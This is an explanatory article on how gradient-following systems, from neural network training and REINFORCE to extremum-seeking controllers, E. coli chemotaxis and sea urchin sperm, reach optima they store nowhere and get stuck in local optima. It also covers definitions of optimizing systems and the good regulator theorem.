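# How gradient-following systems represent an optimum, and how they get stuck in local optima

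## What are an optimum, a gradient and a hill climber?

Gradient following improves a score in small steps. The score depends on quantities that the system can adjust. At each step, the system finds which way the score slopes and moves the quantities a little uphill. Engineers train almost all present-day neural networks this way, and some bacteria use a cruder version to find food. Such a system can reach the best possible state without holding any description of it. It can also stop at a state that is better than its near neighbours but much worse than one further away.

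The score that the adjustments should raise is called the objective. We can picture each possible setting of the adjustable quantities as a place on a map, with the score at that setting as its altitude. The whole surface is called the landscape. *Learning as Hillclimbing in Weight Space*, by the computer scientist Andrew Barto, uses this picture to describe hill climbing, the family of methods that includes gradient following. A hill climber repeatedly takes a step that leads uphill and stops when no such step remains.

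Barto breaks the method into a set of candidate states, an objective f that gives each state a number, and a neighbourhood function that lists the states reachable from any given state by one simple change. A global optimum is a state x whose score f(x) is at least as high as f(y) for every candidate y. A local optimum is a state whose score is at least as high as that of every state in its neighbourhood. Every global optimum is therefore also a local optimum, but below, "local optimum" usually means one that is not global.

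Marvin Minsky pointed out in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), an early survey of the field, that a device that can only pick the better of two attempts has no advantage over trying everything, because it gives no hint about what to try next. The search also needs a neighbourhood, a structure that links similar attempts, so that when one attempt succeeds, the ones near it are worth trying.

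### A landscape with two peaks

Take a landscape with a single adjustable quantity, x, and the objective

f(x) = −x⁴ + 2x² + 0.5x.

From left to right, the ground rises to a peak near x = −0.93, where the height is about 0.52. It dips into a valley near x = −0.13, rises to a higher peak near x = 1.06, where the height is about 1.51, and keeps falling after that. The right-hand peak is the global optimum, and the left-hand one is a local optimum.

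If the climber can only move 0.1 to the left or right, then starting from x = −0.5 it goes to −0.6, then −0.7, and so on to −0.9, where the height is 0.51. It stops there because its neighbours, at −0.8 and −1.0, have heights of only 0.47 and 0.50. If it can also jump 2 in either direction, −0.9 is no longer a local optimum, because 1.1 is now a neighbour and the height there is 1.51. Whether a state is a local optimum therefore depends partly on the moves available, so "small change" must be defined before the term has a meaning.

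When x can vary smoothly, the climber has no need to test its neighbours one by one if it can work out the slope, which is the rate at which the height changes as x increases. For this landscape calculus gives

slope at x = −4x³ + 4x + 0.5.

A positive slope means that uphill lies to the right, a negative one that it lies to the left. Gradient ascent, the simplest form of gradient following, repeats a single instruction:

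new x = old x + (step size × slope at old x).

Both runs use a step size of 0.1. The first starts at x = −0.5, where the slope is 0.5 − 2 + 0.5 = −1, so its first step leads to −0.5 − 0.1 = −0.6. The slope there is −1.036, so the next step leads to about −0.704. The second run starts at x = 0, where the slope is 0.5, so its first step leads to 0.05. The slope there is about 0.70, so the next step leads to about 0.12. The two runs continue as follows.

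| Step | x, starting from −0.5 | Height | x, starting from 0 | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.500 | 0.19 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −0.600 | 0.29 | 0.050 | 0.03 |
| 2 | −0.704 | 0.39 | 0.120 | 0.09 |
| 3 | −0.796 | 0.47 | 0.217 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −0.862 | 0.50 | 0.350 | 0.41 |
| 5 | −0.901 | 0.51 | 0.523 | 0.73 |
| 10 | −0.930 | 0.52 | 1.057 | 1.51 |

The run from −0.5 ends on the lower peak, and the run from 0 ends on the higher one. But the run from −0.5 starts higher and stays higher until the fifth step, so a run's height early on is poor evidence of where it will finish.

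The instruction the climber follows in these runs doesn't contain the positions of the two peaks, 1.06 and −0.93. A mathematician could find them by solving for where the slope formula equals zero, so in that sense the formula determines where the peaks are. The climber instead puts its current x into the formula, gets one number back and moves. Barto says hill climbing is so widespread because each step needs only local information and no record of earlier steps. The climber doesn't even need the formula if it estimates the slope by trial.

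The other feature is that following the instruction doesn't reveal which peak the climber has reached. The slope is zero at both, so x stops changing in either case. Measuring the curvature (how the slope changes) would help a little. It is positive in the valley and negative at both peaks, so it would show that the climber is on a peak, but not that a peak three times as high lies across the valley. The climber could learn that only by measuring the height there.

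### Step sizes, basins and level ground

Barto notes that too large a step size can carry the climber over the top to a point lower than the one it left, while too small a step size makes progress unacceptably slow. With a step size of 0.5, the run from x = 0 goes to 0.25, 0.97 and 1.34, passing the higher peak, and the steep slope on the far side then sends it back to −0.53, across the valley from that peak. With a step size of 0.001, the run climbs to the higher peak without overshooting but takes about a thousand steps to reach x = 1.05, compared with nine at a step size of 0.1.

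A point's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a method ends there. If the steps are small enough, the valley near −0.13 divides this landscape into two basins, with starts to its right leading to the higher peak and starts to its left to the lower one. Starts at −0.12 and −0.13 therefore finish almost two units apart. Basins depend on the method as well as the landscape, because larger steps can carry a climber across the valley. At x = 2 the slope is −23.5, so even a step size of 0.1 sends the climber to −0.35, after which it climbs the lower peak. The lecture slides *Optimization in Machine Learning* make the general point that small differences in starting point or step size can change the result drastically.

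With more than one adjustable quantity, each has its own slope, and the list of these slopes is the gradient. It points in the direction of the objective's steepest increase. The same slides use the surface x₁² − x₂², whose gradient is (2x₁, −2x₂). At the point (1, 1) the gradient is (2, −2), so a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves x₁ to 1.2 and x₂ to 0.8, and the height rises from 0 to 0.8.

At the point (0, 0) on this surface, both slopes are zero, so gradient ascent stops, even though the surface rises in both directions along x₁. This is a saddle point, where the surface rises in some directions and falls in others. Any point where the gradient is zero is a stationary point, whether it is a peak, a valley bottom, a saddle point or on level ground. Barto simplifies by treating a zero gradient as the mark of a local maximum; the textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* lists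 saddle points alongside local optima as places where gradients vanish. A plateau is a wider region where the score is flat or nearly flat, so the gradient gives little or no direction.

Often the goal is to reduce a number, such as an error or a cost, and that number is called a loss. If the loss is −f(x), the two peaks become two valleys, and the method, now called gradient descent, subtracts the slope instead of adding it. At x = −0.5 the slope of the loss is +1, so the first step again leads to −0.6, and every later value of x in the table stays the same. As Barto observes, the two problems mirror each other exactly, so "optimum" can mean either the highest point of a score or the lowest point of a loss.

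### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of several categories. The numbers in those calculations that training can change are called weights. *Deep Learning*, a review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), likens the weights to knobs and reports that a typical system of that time had hundreds of millions of them. The landscape of such a network has a horizontal direction for each weight, where the two-peak example had only one, x. A landscape with that many directions can't be drawn, but the rule above for moving across it still applies.

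Supervised learning, the most common form of training, starts from examples with known answers, such as photographs labeled "house", "car", "person" or "pet". The network computes a score for each possible label, and a formula measures how far these scores are from the correct ones. The loss is the average of this error over the examples. The gradient has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. The training program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

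Nudging each weight in turn to find its slope would take far too long at this scale. Backpropagation computes all the slopes together using the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the effects along a chain of causes. If raising a weight by 0.001 raises an intermediate result by 0.002, and the loss falls five times as fast as that result rises, then the slope of the loss for that weight is 2 × (−5) = −10. If a weight affects the loss by several routes, the products for the routes add up. The program starts at the output, where it compares the network's answer with the right one, and works back towards the input, using the slopes for one layer of calculations to find those for the layer before. The method requires calculations smooth enough that small changes in a weight have small, predictable effects.

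Calculating the gradient over the whole collection of examples would still take a lot of computation for a single step. Most practitioners therefore run the network on a small random batch, average the gradient over that batch, take a step, and move on to another batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent because each random batch gives only a noisy estimate of the true slope. The noise makes the path downhill jittery, and a given step may well make the average loss worse. After training, practitioners test the network on a separate set of examples, because a network can have a low loss on the training examples and still do poorly on new ones.

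Training on reward, or reinforcement learning, works without known answers. The system acts and receives a number that rates its action. Suppose the photograph shows a pet and the network answers "car". A label would show that the score for "pet" should go up and the others should go down. A reward of zero shows only that "car" earned nothing, so the system has to try other answers to find out which would earn something.

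Barto gives the average squared error between actual and desired outputs as the usual objective for supervised networks, and the probability of reward as one example of an objective for networks that learn from reward. A network that learns from reward serves as a policy, which means that it assigns a probability to each action or answer available in a given situation. Training shifts probability towards the actions that earned more reward. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the weights is called the policy gradient, and the training program usually has to estimate it from the actions the policy happened to take. Changing the weights changes which actions the policy tends to take, and therefore the data used to calculate the next step. This doesn't happen in supervised learning on a fixed set of examples. Developers of language models, the networks that produce text, commonly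 use both kinds of training. They start with existing text, where the known answer is whatever comes next, and train with reward afterwards.

The small example with two peaks raises the questions that matter for these much larger systems. If the number 1.06 appears nowhere in the climber's instruction, in what sense does the system represent its optimum, and how does it get there? The climber also followed the exact slope of the function it was meant to maximize, which few real systems can do. A network follows a noisy estimate, and often the slope of a substitute for what its designers want, so what must still correspond to what for it to reach the optimum? Finally, the run from −0.5 stopped at about a third of the maximum height. Why do such systems stop early, and does the same thing happen to a network with hundreds of millions of weights?

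## How can a system reach an optimum that it stores nowhere?

The climber in the two-peak example calculated its slope from a formula. Minsky considers a case with no formula, where we have a black box with several input knobs and a single output reading that we want to make as large as possible. We can only turn the knobs slightly and watch the reading.

The machine he describes for this job, the hill climber of Howland, Minsky and Selfridge, has one unit for each knob. Each unit holds an average setting, adds a small variation to it (the jitter, which may be random), and correlates the jitter with changes in the reading. The unit slowly moves the average setting up if the reading tends to be higher when the knob is slightly above that setting, and down if the reading tends to be higher when the knob is slightly below it. All the units do this at the same time, each using only its own jitter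 and the one shared reading.

### Why jitter reveals the slope

Take a single knob with average setting m and jitter d, so that the knob stands at m + d. If the score is smooth and the jitter small, the score changes almost in a straight line between nearby settings:

score at (m + d) ≈ score at m + slope × d.

Multiplying both sides by d gives

d × score at (m + d) ≈ d × score at m + slope × d².

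Now average over many jitters. Upward and downward jitters balance, so the average of d is zero and the first term on the right drops out. This leaves

average of (jitter × score) ≈ slope × average of (jitter²).

Suppose the score is S = −(x − 3)², a single hill with its peak at x = 3, and the unit starts at x = 0 with a jitter of plus or minus 0.1. The score is −(−2.9)² = −8.41 at x = 0.1 and −(−3.1)² = −9.61 at x = −0.1. Multiplying each jitter by its score gives −0.841 and 0.961, which average 0.06. Dividing that average by the mean squared jitter, 0.01, gives an estimated slope of 6. The slope from calculus, −2(x − 3), is also 6 at x = 0. The match is exact because this hill has the same curvature everywhere. On a hill whose curvature varies, a small error remains, and it shrinks as the jitter gets smaller.

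If the unit moves by a tenth of the estimated slope each time, it goes from 0 to 0.6 and then to 1.08, covering a fifth of the remaining distance to 3 with every move. At x = 3 the score is −0.01 on both sides, so the two products cancel and the setting does not change.

The unit contains an average setting, a jitter size, a step size and a way to average. The optimum, 3, is a property of the black box and isn't stored in the unit. If we substitute a box whose score is −(x − 5)², the same unit goes to 5. The setting equals 3 at the end of the original climb, but the unit never held 3 as a target or measured its distance from it. The update rule and the environment together determine the optimum, without a stored description of it. We can call this an implicit representation, while leaving open whether it amounts to representing a goal.

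Minsky's units also include filters that remove the constant part of each signal. Without them, the products are −0.841 and 0.961, each about fifteen times the size of the average the unit needs, 0.06. If the jitter is random, the upward and downward trials won't balance exactly, and after 225 trials the typical error in the average is still as large as 0.06. When the unit first subtracts the average score, −9.01, the two readings become 0.6 and −0.6, and the product is 0.06 on every trial.

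### A steady oscillation in place of random jitter

Control engineers use the same idea, which they call extremum seeking, usually with a sine wave as the jitter. Abdelgalil, Aboelkassem and Taha (2022) trace the earliest version to a century-old paper by Leblanc and give a short derivation in *Sea urchin sperm exploit extremum seeking control to find the egg*.

The controller adds a small sine wave to its average setting. On sloping ground the score then rises and falls at the same frequency, by an amount equal to the slope times the size of the wave. A filter keeps this oscillation and discards the constant level. The controller multiplies the filtered signal by the original sine wave, a step known as demodulation. Finally it adds up the products over time (integration), and the running total shifts the average setting. A sine wave averages to zero but its square averages to one half, so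 a steady drift survives:

rate of drift ≈ gain × size of the wave × slope,

where the gain is a constant that the engineer chooses.

On the hill with its peak at 3, a wave of size 0.1 around x = 0 makes the score swing by 0.6 either way, rising when the setting rises. Around x = 5, where the slope is −4, the score swings by 0.4 and falls when the setting rises. Demodulation therefore gives a positive average at x = 0 and a negative one at x = 5. The timing of the swing relative to the wave indicates which direction is uphill, and the size of the swing indicates how steep the hill is. The derivation requires the oscillation to be fast compared with the drift, so that the average setting hardly moves during one cycle.

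Palanikumar, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Model-free source seeking of exponentially convergent unicycle*, applied a scheme of this kind to a small wheeled robot with a light sensor. The robot turns at a constant rate, and its forward speed depends on both an oscillation and the sensor reading. It can seek a lamp without a map or a formula for how brightness varies across the room. They prove that the vehicle ends up in a small region around the optimum, and faster oscillation makes the region smaller, within the limits of the motors and sensors. The proof assumes that the signal has only one stationary point, so it doesn't cover a landscape with two peaks.

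### How E. coli compares the present with the past

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* climbs towards higher concentrations of chemicals such as the amino acid aspartate, a behaviour called chemotaxis. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes how the cell alternates between runs, which are fairly straight and last about a second, and tumbles, which last about a tenth of a second and leave it pointing in a more or less random new direction. Runs that happen to lead up the gradient last longer, so the cell climbs without having to choose a good direction.

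To climb a chemical gradient, a bacterium must detect whether the concentration is rising. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, calculated that in a gradient to which bacteria respond strongly, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell two micrometres long differ by only one part in 10,000. At a concentration where chemotaxis still works, a small sampling volume at either end would hold about 60 molecules, and that number fluctuates randomly by roughly 13%. These fluctuations are so much larger than the difference between the two ends that a cell could not reliably detect the gradient by comparing them at a single moment.

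They tested the alternative, a comparison over time, on *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli*. A rapid mixer moved the bacteria from one uniform concentration of the attractant serine to another in about 0.2 seconds. There was no gradient left when the cells were observed, so a cell that compared its two ends should have swum normally. But cells that had experienced a rise in concentration swam unusually smoothly, for up to five minutes after some of the changes. Cells that had experienced a fall tumbled frequently and took about 12 seconds to recover. Mixing without changing the concentration had no effect.

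Later work measured this memory in *E. coli*. Experimenters tethered a cell to glass by one of its flagella, the rotating filaments that propel it, and gave it a brief pulse of attractant. The rotation that produces runs became more likely for about a second, then less likely than usual for another three. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) concludes that the cell gives concentrations from the past second a positive weight and those from the three seconds before it a negative weight, and responds to the difference. Berg adds that the two weights cancel, so an unchanging concentration produces no response, however high it is. The filters in Minsky's units also remove the constant part of the signal. Mutants that lack two of the enzymes involved in the cell's response still respond to the past second but don't make the comparison.

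The cell averages the most recent concentrations over only about a second. Berg explains that a longer average would smooth out more of the random fluctuation in the number of molecules, but the cell might tumble several times before completing it, and the result would then describe a direction the cell was no longer swimming in. Longer runs wouldn't solve this, because collisions with water molecules turn the cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

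*Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (2024) identifies the signal that matters to *E. coli* as the current rate of change of the logarithm of concentration. For a swimming cell, this equals the slope of the logarithm times the cell's speed along the gradient, which corresponds to slope times jitter. The cell doesn't need to multiply this signal by a stored record of its direction, because its body still points in the direction that produced the signal. It moves with the correlation by continuing to swim. Berg recounts an experiment which shows that the cell has little other information to guide it. When an enzyme produced attractant throughout the liquid, so that the concentration rose everywhere at once, runs became longer in every direction.

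Modestly longer runs up the gradient are enough for steady progress. If a cell swam only straight up or down the gradient at 20 micrometres per second, with upward runs of 1.2 seconds, downward runs of 1 second and tumbles of 0.1 seconds, it would gain 4 micrometres every 2.4 seconds, or about 1.7 micrometres per second. Berg's more realistic simulation, which included random turning in three dimensions, also gave a drift of 1.7 micrometres per second, about 8% of the running speed.

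Grognot and Taute (2021), in *A multiscale 3D chemotaxis assay reveals bacterial navigation mechanisms*, measured the drift by tracking thousands of real *E. coli* cells in a gradient of an aspartate-like attractant. The cells swam at about 30 micrometres per second and drifted up the gradient at 2.7 ± 0.3 micrometres per second, or 9% of their swimming speed. The simulation used a different gradient, so the two percentages are close partly by luck, but in both cases the drift was around a tenth of the swimming speed.

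*E. coli* can reach an optimum that it stores nowhere, even though it loses most of the information available to it. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, reviews work by Mattingly and colleagues, who estimated that only about 1% of the information in the molecules arriving at the cell surface reaches the signal that controls the motors. Yet in their simulations, an ideal cell that used all of this information drifted only a few times as fast. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026) describes conditions in which the drift doesn't depend on noise in the input. A system that follows a gradient in thousands of small steps can tolerate a poor estimate at each one, provided that the errors don't favour a wrong direction.

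### How sea urchin sperm steer

Sea urchin sperm swim along a helix, so they pass alternately through slightly higher and lower concentrations of the attractant that the egg releases. Jikeli, Alvarez and colleagues (2015), in *Sperm navigation along helical paths in 3D chemoattractant landscapes*, tracked freely swimming sperm with a holographic microscope, using light to release attractant in a known pattern. The cells swam at about 200 micrometres per second on helices with a radius of 8.4 micrometres, completing a turn every 0.38 seconds. The concentration they encountered oscillated about twice a second. The curvature of their paths oscillated with it, which gradually bent the axis of the helix towards the gradient.

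Abdelgalil and colleagues match this to extremum seeking. The helix supplies the oscillation, the cell's signalling chemistry acts as the filter, and the steering response demodulates the signal. The cell's to-and-fro movement is at right angles to the axis of the helix, so the oscillation in concentration is strongest when the axis points across the gradient and vanishes when it points along the gradient. This is a mathematical model, and the chemistry's role as a filter is a prediction.

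Jikeli and colleagues partly tested this account by measuring the timing of the response, since this kind of steering works only if the timing is right. In theory, the ideal lag between stimulus and curvature is 180 degrees of the cycle. They measured 206 degrees, with a 95% interval of 185 to 233 that narrowly excludes the ideal. The difference weakens the steering only slightly, because two oscillations that are 26 degrees out of step still have about 90% of the average product they would have in perfect step. The cells also have a response that basic extremum seeking lacks. When the average concentration began to fall, they made a sharp turn that usually put them back on course.

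### Varying actions instead of settings

A system that learns from reward can vary its actions. Its policy gives each action a probability, and we want to know how a change in an adjustable quantity, θ, would affect the expected reward:

expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × reward).

The reward for each action stays the same when θ changes, so only the probabilities contribute to the slope:

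slope of expected reward = sum over actions of (slope of probability × reward).

This isn't yet usable, because it needs the reward for every action, including those the system never tries. The remedy is a rule of calculus: the slope of a logarithm equals the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The slope of a probability is therefore the probability times the slope of its logarithm. Substituting this gives

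slope of expected reward = sum over actions of (probability × slope of log probability × reward).

A system can estimate a sum weighted by its policy's probabilities by averaging over the actions it takes. After each action, it multiplies the reward by the slope of the log probability of that action, then averages these products over many attempts. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE.

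Suppose a policy chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. It chooses A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), a common formula that turns any number θ into a probability. The expected reward is then p, and its slope with respect to θ is p(1 − p). The policy can also estimate this slope by sampling an action and multiplying its reward by the slope of its log probability. For A, which it samples with probability p, the result is 1 × (1 − p). For B, the result is 0 because the reward is 0. The estimate is therefore p(1 − p) on average, which matches the slope of the expected reward.

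This case matches the jittered knob exactly. Let a be 1 when the policy takes A and 0 when it takes B. For either action, the slope of the log probability is a − p, the deviation of a from its average. This deviation averages zero and its square averages p(1 − p), like a jitter with that mean square. The reward rises by 1 when a goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1, and slope times mean squared jitter is again p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.01, because the policy then almost always takes B. Slopes that shrink in this way cause much of the trouble in training on reward.

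Subtracting a constant from the reward also helps, for the same reason. If the rewards were 101 and 100 and p were 0.5, the products would be 50.5 and −50, with an average of 0.25. Subtracting 100.5 from each reward makes the product 0.25 whichever action the policy takes.

### What each system needs

| System | What varies | Score | How it compares | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howland, Minsky and Selfridge's unit | Knob setting | Output reading | Correlates jitter with changes in the reading | Average setting |
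| Extremum seeking | Input, as a sine wave | Measured signal | Multiplies the filtered signal by the sine wave | Average input |
| *E. coli* | Direction after each tumble | Attractant concentration | Weighs the past second against the three before | Length of the run |
| Sea urchin sperm | Position around the helix | Attractant concentration | Picks out the oscillation in concentration | Curvature of the path |
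| REINFORCE | Choice of action | Reward | Multiplies reward by the slope of the log probability | Action probabilities |

Each system needs a score that changes with its state. If the score is the same in every nearby state, the system has no slope to follow and makes no net progress. The system must also sample more than one point, because a single reading is compatible with any slope. Something must then store the earlier reading, or a record of the action taken, until the comparison is complete. The system can do without this memory only if it can take two readings at once. *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that some bacteria do this when they crawl over surfaces, by comparing concentrations across the length of the cell.

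Finally, a rule must link the comparison to the next move, with the right sign. *E. coli* weights recent and earlier concentrations of a repellent in nearly the same way as those of an attractant, but with the opposite sign, so the same machinery that carries it towards aspartate carries it away from a harmful chemical. These parts needn't all be inside the system. The score that *E. coli* climbs, for example, is in the water around it.

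### What it costs to find the direction

A system that tests its knobs one at a time can estimate its slope from two readings per knob, so doubling the number of knobs doubles the work. Minsky called this growth linear "in a sense" and regarded it as the great virtue of hill climbing, since trying every combination of settings becomes hopeless with even a few dozen knobs.

Jittering all the knobs together gives a similar result. Each reading then reflects every knob, so the effects of the other knobs are noise for any one unit. With 101 knobs that have equal slopes and independent jitters, the other 100 effects have random signs and partly cancel, and on a single trial their sum is typically ten times as large as the unit's own effect. Averaging over 100 trials reduces this interference to the size of the unit's effect, and averaging over 10,000 reduces it to a tenth of that size. With 201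 knobs, twice as many trials are needed. Minsky notes that simultaneous jittering usually has an advantage over testing the knobs in turn. The advantage is clearest when the reading itself is noisy, because with simultaneous jittering every reading helps to estimate all the slopes instead of only one.

The estimate assumes that the score is smooth enough for the straight-line approximation to hold across the jitter, and that extra knobs don't make the readings noisier or the individual slopes smaller. It also assumes that the jitters are independent, because if two knobs always move together, there is no way to tell which one mattered. The estimate covers only the work of finding a direction once, and the number of steps to the top may grow much faster. Minsky warned that most interesting problems in which the parts act in combination become exponentially harder as variables are added.

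Backpropagation avoids the trials by using the known formulas that connect the weights to the loss. It finds all the slopes with about as much computation as running the network a few times. In a network with 100 million weights, testing them one by one would take 200 million runs for a single step. The trainer also knows the right answer for each example, but the combination of weights that would produce all those answers isn't stored anywhere, so even with an exact slope the network has to reach it step by step.

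Modern training on reward combines the two methods. The formulas for the policy's probabilities are known, so backpropagation can compute the slope of an action's log probability with respect to every weight. The process that turns the action into a reward can remain a black box, such as a game, a human judge or a program that runs the submitted code. The system tries different actions while holding the weights fixed, so it doesn't have to test each weight separately. But it still learns about the black box only by trying things, and a long answer from a language model may involve thousands of word choices that share a single reward.

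## Does such a system represent its goal or model its world?

The jittering unit described earlier settles at 3 on one black box and at 5 on another, although it stores neither number. Saying that its goal is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second could mean only that the unit tends towards that state. It could also mean that the unit stores a description of the state, or that it contains a model of what it steers, meaning information about how its surroundings respond to its actions. These properties can occur separately. A ball in a bowl tends towards the bottom but stores nothing. A note that reads "21 °C" describes a temperature but doesn't bring a room to it, and a weather simulation models the atmosphere without steering it.

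### Tending towards a state

Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move into a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, such as a ball together with its bowl, or a thermostat together with the room. If we push the ball part of the way up the side of the bowl, it rolls back to the bottom. A billiard table with moving balls is not an optimizing system, because if we nudge one of the balls, they come to rest in a different arrangement. A satellite isn't one either, because a nudge sends it into a new orbit and it doesn't tend to return to the old one.

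Most computer programs fail this test, but gradient descent can pass it. Suppose a program finds the square root of two by taking small steps down the slope of (x² − 2)². If someone replaces its current estimate with another positive number, the remaining steps still lead to the same answer.

The target needn't be the best state available. If we push the small-step climber a short way off the lower of the two peaks, it climbs back to that peak, so the climber and the landscape together form an optimizing system whose target is a local optimum.

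The definition is easy to satisfy. A metal bar settles at an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, yet few people would say that the bar has a goal. The size of the basin also depends on the description we choose. If we add variables that always return to zero, the basin grows and the target set stays the same size.

Flint also considers whether a tiny change could give the system a new target while leaving it otherwise working as before. Turning a thermostat's dial does this, but moving the ball's resting place requires reshaping the bowl. This test comes closer to detecting a stored goal but isn't conclusive. If a thermostat's sensor reads two degrees too low, the room ends up two degrees warmer, even though the sensor stores no target.

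### Many candidates or a single path

Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes two ways of reaching a target. A selection process produces a candidate, gets feedback on how good it is and tries another, and only the final choice counts. Training a network by gradient descent is usually like this, because the early versions don't have to be good. A control process gets a single attempt in which every move counts. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies one path, each turn affects which turns remain possible, and the full result comes too late to use. *E. coli* is also a controller, since it can't undo a run in the wrong direction.

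Demski was responding to a narrower definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans and scores them by an explicitly represented objective. That definition excludes thermostats and plants. Demski likens plants to very complex thermostats because they achieve complicated things in varied surroundings with no apparent stored target.

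The ball in the bowl passes Flint's test but has no sensors or actuators, so it is hardly a controller. A thermostat and its room also pass if the heater is strong enough for the weather. The thermostat is a controller, and it usually stores its target as a dial setting. Demski points out that a device with many sensors and actuators could make similar corrections without storing the target in any one place.

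A missile can follow an aircraft from any launch position within range. It may use a simple model to track the aircraft, but Demski thinks it probably calculates its steering from formulas rather than by comparing possible flight paths, though he isn't certain how real missiles work.

A strong chess program tends to reach won positions from many starting positions, whatever a weaker opponent does. Each move it plays affects the real game, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by selection, generating many continuations and scoring them. To do this, it needs the rules of chess, which serve as its model, and a stored rule for scoring positions.

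| System | Tends towards | Method | Stored target | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a bowl | Bottom of the bowl | Gravity and friction | None | None |
| Thermostat | A range of temperatures | Control | Dial setting | None |
| Guided missile | The aircraft | Control | Tracked position | Simple, of the aircraft's position |
| Chess program | Won positions | Control, using selection | Scoring rule | Rules of chess |

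The thermostat does its job without anything an engineer would call a model. A well-known theorem appears to rule this out.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, set out to show that anyone who designs a regulator has to make a model, whether explicitly or not. Their proof has four premises:

- The system produces events, such as cold, mild and hot days, with fixed probabilities.
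- The regulator responds to each event with an action, possibly chosen at random, so a table of the probability of each action given each event describes it completely.
- The event and the action together determine an outcome, such as the temperature of a room.
- A regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible.

Entropy measures how scattered the outcomes are. It equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome, and is zero when the outcome is always the same. It does not depend on whether the outcome is desirable, so a regulator that always leaves the room at 5 °C achieves the lowest possible entropy.

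The proof starts by showing that an optimal regulator can mix different actions in response to the same event only if they all produce the same outcome. If two of the actions led to different outcomes, the regulator would not be optimal, because we could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction made the outcome probabilities more unequal. For example, two outcomes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.97 bits, while probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give only 0.88 bits.

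Since the mixed actions have the same effect, we can keep one for each event and drop the others. The regulator is then a mapping from events to actions. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because its actions correspond to the system's events through this mapping.

The title makes this claim about every good regulator, but the proof covers only the simplest ones. Suppose a radiator and a fan heater warm a room equally well, and a regulator tosses a coin on cold days to decide which to use. This regulator is optimal, but it isn't a mapping from events to actions. Conant and Ashby acknowledge such regulators and call them "unnecessarily complex". Their abstract, unlike the title, restricts the claim to regulators that are both successful and as simple as possible.

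The theorem also uses "model" in a very weak sense. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping could assign the same action to every event. In a deep cellar that stays at 12 °C whatever the weather, a regulator that does nothing is optimal, and by this definition it is a model of the weather. The theorem establishes that an optimal regulator never needs to act at random.

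### The internal model principle

The internal model principle, from control engineering, is a more rigorous result for a narrower class of systems. Under this principle, a controller that completely removes the effect of a disturbance, or follows a moving target without lasting error, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance or the target signal (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*).

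Suppose a room loses 2 degrees an hour through a window, and a controller heats it by half a degree an hour for each degree it is below its target. The heating balances the loss only when the room is 4 degrees too cold, so the room stays at that error. Suppose the controller also keeps a running total of its errors and adds heat in proportion to that total. If the temperature settles, the total must have stopped changing, which happens only when the error is zero. The heat from the total then supplies exactly the 2 degrees an hour that the room loses, although nobody gave the controller that number.

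The disturbance in this example is constant, and a running total can generate a constant signal because it holds its value when its input is zero. If the disturbance rose and fell in a daily cycle, the controller would need an internal oscillator with a period of a day. In both cases the controller copies the generator of the disturbance, which is much less than a model of the room.

The principle assumes that the controlled system is linear, so that doubling its inputs doubles its response, and that its properties stay constant over time. It assumes the same of the process that generates the disturbance. It applies only if the error also shrinks to zero robustly, that is, even when the room differs somewhat from the designer's figures. A designer who knew the heat loss exactly could set the heater to 2 degrees an hour and leave out the running total, but an error would return as soon as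 the insulation changed. Ruffini notes that versions for nonlinear systems need further conditions and that none is as general. An on-off thermostat is nonlinear and never removes its error completely, so the principle doesn't require it to contain a model.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that does cover the thermostat. The theorem applies to every good regulator in a deterministic world that changes in discrete steps, but it uses a different definition of having a model.

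At each step the regulator is in some internal state x, which determines its action, and the environment is in some state y. The environment responds to the action by moving to a new state and producing a sensor reading, and the regulator then updates its own state. An observer chooses a good set G of all pairs (x, y) that count as success. The regulator is good if there is a nonempty regulating set R that lies inside G and is forward-closed, which means that every pair in R leads to a pair in R. A system that starts in R therefore stays in G forever.

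For a thermostat, let the temperature be a whole number that rises by 1 at each step when the heater is on and falls by 1 when it is off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 °C or below, "warm" at 24 °C or above, and "middle" in between. The thermostat switches on at "cold", switches off at "warm", and stays as it is at "middle". Its internal state is either on or off. The good set contains every pair of temperature and internal state in which the temperature is from 19 to 25 °C.

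Starting at 20 with the heater on, the temperature rises to 21, 22 and 23. At 24 the heater switches off, and the temperature falls through 23, 22 and 21 to 20, where the heater switches on again. The eight pairs in this cycle form a regulating set:

- on, with a temperature of 20, 21, 22 or 23;
- off, with a temperature of 24, 23, 22 or 21.

Virgo and colleagues attribute beliefs to the regulator by reading this list one internal state at a time. When the thermostat is on, they interpret it as believing that the temperature is from 20 to 23, and when it is off, from 21 to 24.

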